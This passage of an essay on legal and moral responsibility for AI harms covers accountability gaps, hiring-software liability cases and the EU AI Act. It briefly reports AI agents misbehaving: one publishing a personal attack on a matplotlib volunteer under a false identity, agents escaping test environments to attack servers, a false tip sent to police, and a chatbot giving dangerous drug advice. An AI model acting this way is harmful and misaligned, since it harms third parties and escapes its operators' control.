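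wrong answers = 200,000 × 1/50 = 4,000

serious injuries = 4,000 × 1/400 = 10

If the database would prevent nine of the ten injuries and costs $45,000 a year to connect and run, each injury prevented costs $5,000. A pharmacy that declines to spend this is at fault.

By this standard, a developer can be blameless for some harms. Before Betley and colleagues published their experiment on insecure code, an engineer might have expected fine-tuning to have odd effects, but that expectation was too vague to suggest any precaution.

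### What the word "unintended" hides

People who defend themselves by saying a harm was unintended often mean that they could not have foreseen it. Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, trace this confusion to a 1936 article by the sociologist Robert Merton, whose title referred to "unanticipated" consequences. Later writers mostly said "unintended" instead, which makes it easy to overlook harms that people expected but did not intend.

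Parvin and Pollock describe a conversation about a "smart city" system that clears traffic for ambulances. One person raises mass surveillance, hacking, and the long wait patients will face at the hospital. The other, an enthusiast for the system, replies that there are always unintended consequences and considers the matter closed. When pressed, he says that policy is somebody else's job and that hospitals have a separate budget. Parvin and Pollock call this the "angel trick", after an angel who merely follows God's orders and claims power over only a small area. Some of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed talked in much the same way.

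The conversation is a composite of the writers' own encounters, so it cannot show how often people use the phrase as an excuse. But it does show why an inquiry should never stop at "unintended". The useful next question is whether anyone expected the harm and, if nobody did, what it would have taken to find out.

Some outcomes are unforeseeable, as Merton acknowledged in his article. He listed three obstacles to foresight: ignorance, error, and "the imperious immediacy of interest", which is wanting one result so much that one ignores the others. People who ignore other results for this reason usually deserve blame. Ignorance excuses people only if they could not have obtained the missing knowledge. It does not excuse the makers of the early face-analysis programs, because a small test would have revealed the errors.

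### Arrangements that leave nobody to answer

Deserving blame for an outcome is different from having to answer for it. Nguyen and colleagues argue in *No One to Blame* that some combinations of people, technology and institutions make accountability impossible. They reviewed 15 papers and reanalysed interviews with 27 AI professionals (13 with technical backgrounds, seven with legal and seven with sociotechnical). From these they drew up 20 conditions that undermine accountability and turned each into a question, such as whether a person formally in charge has the authority to intervene. Two conditions came up only in the interviews. Some practitioners had never encountered the standards that were supposed to govern their work, and some asserted that nobody can punish an AI system.

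They then applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out long tasks on its own, and found that 17 of the 20 conditions were present. Hundreds of people have contributed to OpenClaw, but none is its designated owner. Its licence disclaims all liability, and nobody has a switch that stops every copy. In one incident, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts, rejected code that an OpenClaw agent had submitted. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had a blog and accounts in the name of an invented person, and for more than a week nobody could identify who was running it. By the volunteer's estimate, about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

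The count of 17 is less serious than it sounds. Any software would meet at least three of the conditions, because they concern things the agent lacks, such as legal personhood or the ability to learn from punishment. Nguyen and colleagues worked from three public sources and acknowledge that they picked the most autonomous agent on public record, so the count is weak evidence about a product like the CV assistant, where a contract names the companies on both sides. The interviews are limited too, since they came from a broader project and did not ask about every condition.

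In the paper, "impossible" means impossible under the current arrangement. A company can fix some conditions just by naming an owner, and new laws or different incentives would fix others. Only those that depend on what machines lack, such as remorse, cannot be fixed. For these, Nguyen and colleagues suggest making people liable regardless of fault, or restricting the system's use.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Hilbert mainly asks who is at fault and how much, while Nguyen and colleagues ask whether anyone will have to explain themselves to a court, a regulator or the public. Both could be right about the attack on the matplotlib volunteer. Whoever set the agent running and left it alone may have deserved blame from the first hour, but the volunteer had nobody to question. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) compares this kind of problem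 to stepping in chewing gum, which someone is to blame for dropping even if you never find out who. Matthias made a different claim, that there is no culprit.

They do disagree about how easy it is to find the people responsible. Hilbert writes that an identifiable person or company makes each layer, and that existing law can handle most cases. He concedes that the law has gaps in four areas: dividing responsibility among many companies, proving fault inside an opaque model, dealing with harm that appears after deployment, and providing remedies quickly enough. He expects targeted reforms to close these gaps, but Nguyen and colleagues expect those who profit from the present arrangements to resist reform. Hilbert is more convincing about commercial products, since a customer can usually find out who sold the service. The OpenClaw incident is evidence against his view when anyone can download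 an agent and run it under a false name.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a harder case, in which people come to trust a particular AI to settle a certain kind of dispute and it keeps working after its owner dies. Years later, the world has changed and the AI's rulings begin to do harm. Hilbert could still trace the system to the owner's decisions, and the owner may deserve blame for making no plans. But a dead owner cannot explain the rulings, correct them or compensate anyone. Whoever hosts such a system could require a named successor from the start, and switch it off if nobody takes over.

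## How the law divides responsibility between companies

Someone seeking compensation for a harm has to name a defendant that a court can order to pay. This is fairly easy with commercial hiring software, because several companies usually contributed to each rejection. The harder problem is that each company may have followed the rules that apply to it.

### One rejection and four companies

In the earlier example of the retailer's warehouse job, suppose the software firm bought its recruiters' ratings from a data vendor and started from a model developer's pretrained model. The finished product satisfied the four-fifths rule when the firm tested it with a cut-off of 60 points, but fails at the retailer's cut-off of 70.

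| Company | What it did | Its defence | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | Sold recruiters' old ratings | It had the right to sell them and had removed the names | Which models would learn from them |
| Model developer | Supplied the pretrained model | It published the documents the law requires | How its customer would score candidates |
| Software firm | Built the ranking model | Its product passed the test | The retailer's cut-off and applicants |
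| Retailer | Set the cut-off | It bought a tested product and treated equal scores equally | The ratings, and how the model uses them |

American anti-discrimination law assumes that an employer controls its whole hiring process, so the retailer is the obvious defendant. But as Sharma and Molamohammadi point out, the retailer cannot repair the model, the software firm cannot change the cut-off, and no rule requires them to coordinate. They argue that the law helps create this gap in responsibility because it gives each company separate duties and makes no one responsible for how the parts interact.

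They go further and claim that no single company could audit the whole system even if all of them cooperated. That seems too strong. The retailer can count its rejections by sex without looking inside the model, which is enough to discover the problem. It needs the other companies only to find the cause. A sensible law would therefore require the employer to count its rejections and its suppliers to help explain the result.

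### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, places duties on employers that use automated hiring tools but none on the vendors that supply them. Employers must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Vendors can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

Sharma and Molamohammadi cite a study in which researchers searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, meaning that only about 5 per cent of the employers had posted one. The researchers called this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law or has decided that the law does not cover its tool. An employer whose recruiters make the final choice has some room to argue that its software merely assists them.

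*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation per day, which is large enough to matter if imposed. But in December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement was weak. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems.

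### Mobley v. Workday

The main American employment discrimination laws cover employers, employment agencies and unions, so a software vendor can argue that it is not covered. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which began in 2023, is the leading test of that argument. The court decided that Workday was not an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

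A ruling of 22 June 2026 went further under California law. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent must depend on its customers' liability. Judge Rita Lin disagreed and held that a vendor in this position is directly responsible for its own part in the screening, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* explains. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also let proceed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in employment. Workday says that its tools consider only qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

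Much of the case concerns disparate impact, a legal doctrine that lets people challenge a practice that disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Workday has argued that the federal age discrimination law does not give job applicants this protection, and two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin rejected the argument this year, HR Dive reports, but a higher court could still reverse her.

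In May 2025 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a single age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday had warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. The judge replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. In the filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises, Workday says that its customers make the decisions and configure the features themselves, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcome, rejection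 or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail anyway. If an employer interviews four applicants in 100 and biased software cuts this to two, rejections rise only from 96 to 98. Workday's point about who was scored is better, though applicants can hardly know whether they were scored without records from Workday and its customers. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

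### Roles in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers suppliers as well as employers. It gives each company duties according to its role, and a company can have more than one role. A developer that puts a product on the market under its own name is a "provider" under the Act. The Act treats a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, separately from the systems that companies build with it. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* compares such models to building blocks, which become part of an AI system once someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

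| Role | In the hiring case | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Model developer | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, summarise the training data | August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Software firm | Manage risks, examine the data for bias, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, check conformity before sale | 2 December 2027 |
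| Deployer of a high-risk system | Retailer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs, tell applicants about it | 2 December 2027 |

Software that filters or ranks job applicants counts as high-risk under the Act. The Act gives the data vendor no role of its own, so the software firm is responsible for the quality of the ratings it buys. A parser sold separately might also escape the high-risk rules, because the Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task. Its preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. Yet a job missing from the parser's output was enough to cause the rejection. The software firm should make sure its contract with the parser's maker covers such errors.

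The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July, mainly because the technical standards were late. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, now start on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* stresses that the dates for general-purpose models did not change.

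A European applicant the retailer rejects this month must therefore rely on older law. Equality law can require the employer to disprove discrimination once the applicant has shown facts that suggest it. Data protection law may also apply to the software firm. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily.

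The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act previously gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, but lawmakers accepted that deployers can cause bias too, as the retailer did with its cut-off.

The other change is a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make images of child abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks it by selling a system for that purpose, or by selling one that foreseeably and repeatably makes such images without reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to make them. Holding providers responsible for what they can foresee, and deployers only for what they intend, suits their different powers. After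 Reuters' tests of Grok, xAI would have struggled to argue that it could not foresee more such images.

### How a customer becomes a provider

A company that buys a system can take on the provider's duties by changing it. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A retailer does the third if it tells a general office chatbot to rank CVs. If the retailer buys CV-ranking software instead, retraining the model on its own staff records would probably be a substantial modification, but moving a cut-off score within a range the software firm had planned for would not.

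The original provider must then cooperate and hand over information, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This exception is generous because a chatbot company can avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms, leaving the retailer with duties it may be unable to perform.

The Commission's guidelines use a different test for changes to general-purpose models. As a rough rule, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if its changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the original took 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. A software firm that fine-tunes the model with 10^20 operations is far below that threshold.

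Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines make clear who must ensure that a smaller modification complies, so possibly nobody has to update the model's documents. The software firm must still document its high-risk hiring system, but many fine-tuned models never become part of a high-risk system. The amount of computing used to modify a model is also a poor measure of how much the change matters, as Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code showed.

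### Harm done during testing

The Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service in the EU, or put systems or general-purpose models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It exempts research, testing and development before that point, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers tests in which an AI agent escapes the test environment and harms someone.

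The argument for exemption is that the exemption covers tests of models that are not yet on sale. The Act's definition of real-world testing also refers to trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Breaking into a stranger's server is not an agent's intended purpose, so a test in which this happens arguably falls outside that definition.

One counterargument is that an agent with live internet access is already acting in the real world, whatever its developer planned. The exemption also ends when a model goes on the market, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for about nine months when it sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks from development as well as use. The argument based on the date of sale is the clearest, but it does not cover unreleased models. The duty to reduce risks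 from development would mean little for those models if it began only at release.

The Act would matter only for incidents with a link to the EU, such as the OpenAI agents' posts on a German wiki. Tests exempt from the Act are still subject to other laws, including those against breaking into computers. In the United States, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks by its agents and models. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). The allegation therefore covers testing, whether or not the models were on sale.

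### Defective software in Europe

The AI Act allows regulators to fine companies but does not give the people they harm a right to compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does, for some kinds of harm. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. It does not cover free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

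An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that anybody was careless. Take the customer who bled after the pharmacy's chatbot told her she could combine ibuprofen with warfarin. The directive would help her in several ways:

- If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as the error rates from their tests.
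- If a company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or its causal role when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and her claim is likely to be right.
- The pharmacy chain answers as the maker of the chatbot, and the model developer may answer as the maker of a defective component. She can claim the full amount from either, and they can then settle the shares between themselves.
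- A company cannot escape by showing that the defect arose after the sale if it came from an update under the company's control.

Blycha and colleagues add that courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on the market. The claimant might still lose. The directive's preamble says that mere information is not a product, and in 2021 the EU's highest court held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot differs from a newspaper because the software itself composes the advice, but no ruling has settled whether that difference matters.

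The rejected job applicant would get nothing under the directive, which covers injury, property damage and data loss but not discrimination or lost salary. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of this gap by making carelessness easier to prove in ordinary compensation claims and letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal, and consumer and civil-society groups have called for new liability rules.

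The argument is strongest for people like the applicant. Equality law already helps them against the employer, but they also need evidence from the software firm, and the disclosure rules for defective products do not help them get it.

### Blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was more at fault. The law removes one defense but does not decide which company pays. Courts were already skeptical of this defense. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares.

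Connecticut has a similar rule for hiring. Since October 2026, employers there cannot use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, Mills reports.

Colorado tried to divide the duties more evenly with a 2024 law that would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. After postponing the law, legislators replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law mostly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and offer human review. These duties should help an applicant find out that a job was lost from their CV, but they will do less about a pattern that shows up only across thousands of decisions.

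In June 2026 a German court held Google responsible for false statements in its AI summaries of search results. It treated the summaries as Google's own content rather than merely as pointers to other websites. Because Google made both the model and the search engine, the court did not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer. The decision does not bind other German courts, but if other courts adopt its reasoning, a company that publishes a model's text under its own name will find it hard to blame the sources for errors.

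### What contracts can settle

Companies also divide responsibility by contract. Usage terms forbid certain uses. Under an indemnity, one company promises to cover the other's losses, and an audit right lets a customer, or an expert it appoints, examine the supplier's system. These terms do not bind the applicant, who has signed no contract with the software firm.

A promise to cover another company's losses may cover only a small part of them if the contract sets a limit. Suppose the retailer pays $40,000 a year for the hiring software, and the software firm promises to cover discrimination claims up to one year's fees. If a court orders the retailer to pay $600,000, the software firm contributes $40,000 and the retailer bears the other $560,000, or 93 per cent, even if the ratings caused most of the gap.

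A company's ability to refuse such terms depends largely on its size. A national retailer can probably insist on an audit right from a small software firm. The small firm has little chance of getting one from a large model developer, which offers thousands of customers the same standard terms. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* explains that products built around one model's peculiarities are costly to move to another, which further weakens the customer's position. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) also argues that companies controlling scarce inputs, such as computing power and models, can set the terms of access. Because the software firm has the least bargaining power of the three, it may owe the retailer an indemnity, receive none from the developer, and end up with most of the risk.

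Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that contracts specify who repairs bias in the training data and who repairs it in the settings, how quickly, and at whose expense. In the hiring case, a cheaper clause could also have required the software firm to report selection rates at every cut-off from 50 to 80. Before choosing 70, the hiring manager would then have seen the women's rate fall below 80 per cent of the men's.

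### Who should pay

One approach is to make companies pay according to what they controlled. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, support a version of this for regulated businesses, such as banks. The business that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible, but regulators would also consider what its suppliers contributed, knew and could have prevented. Microsoft, itself a large supplier, helped fund the research. This approach puts the cost on companies that can prevent the next accident, but an injured person has to work out who controlled what, and the companies often hold the relevant records or never kept them. Hilbert's layers would help to organise that inquiry, but the injured person would still need to find the evidence.

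Another approach is to hold liable whichever company can best afford to pay, usually the model developer. The injured person gets compensated, and a large company can insure itself or spread the cost over all its customers. But the pharmacy chain that ignored two complaints would then have less reason to respond to a third. Developers might also stop selling to small firms whose conduct they cannot check.

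Companies could instead pay into a shared fund that compensates people without asking who was at fault. The United States has a similar fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a small tax on each dose. A fund can pay when nobody was careless, or when nobody can find the person running an agent under a false name. But careful companies subsidise careless ones unless contributions rise with claims. A fund may also leave a defect undiscovered, because no company has to explain itself in court.

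Control is the best basis for the final division of liability between companies, but the injured person should not have to wait for that division to be compensated. The Product Liability Directive handles this well. It lets the person recover everything from one liable company, which can then pursue the others. It also lets member states use compensation schemes when no liable company exists or can pay. A similar rule for discrimination would let the rejected applicant claim from either the retailer or the software firm. The two companies could then argue about the cut-off between themselves, since they have the contract, the scores and the test results.
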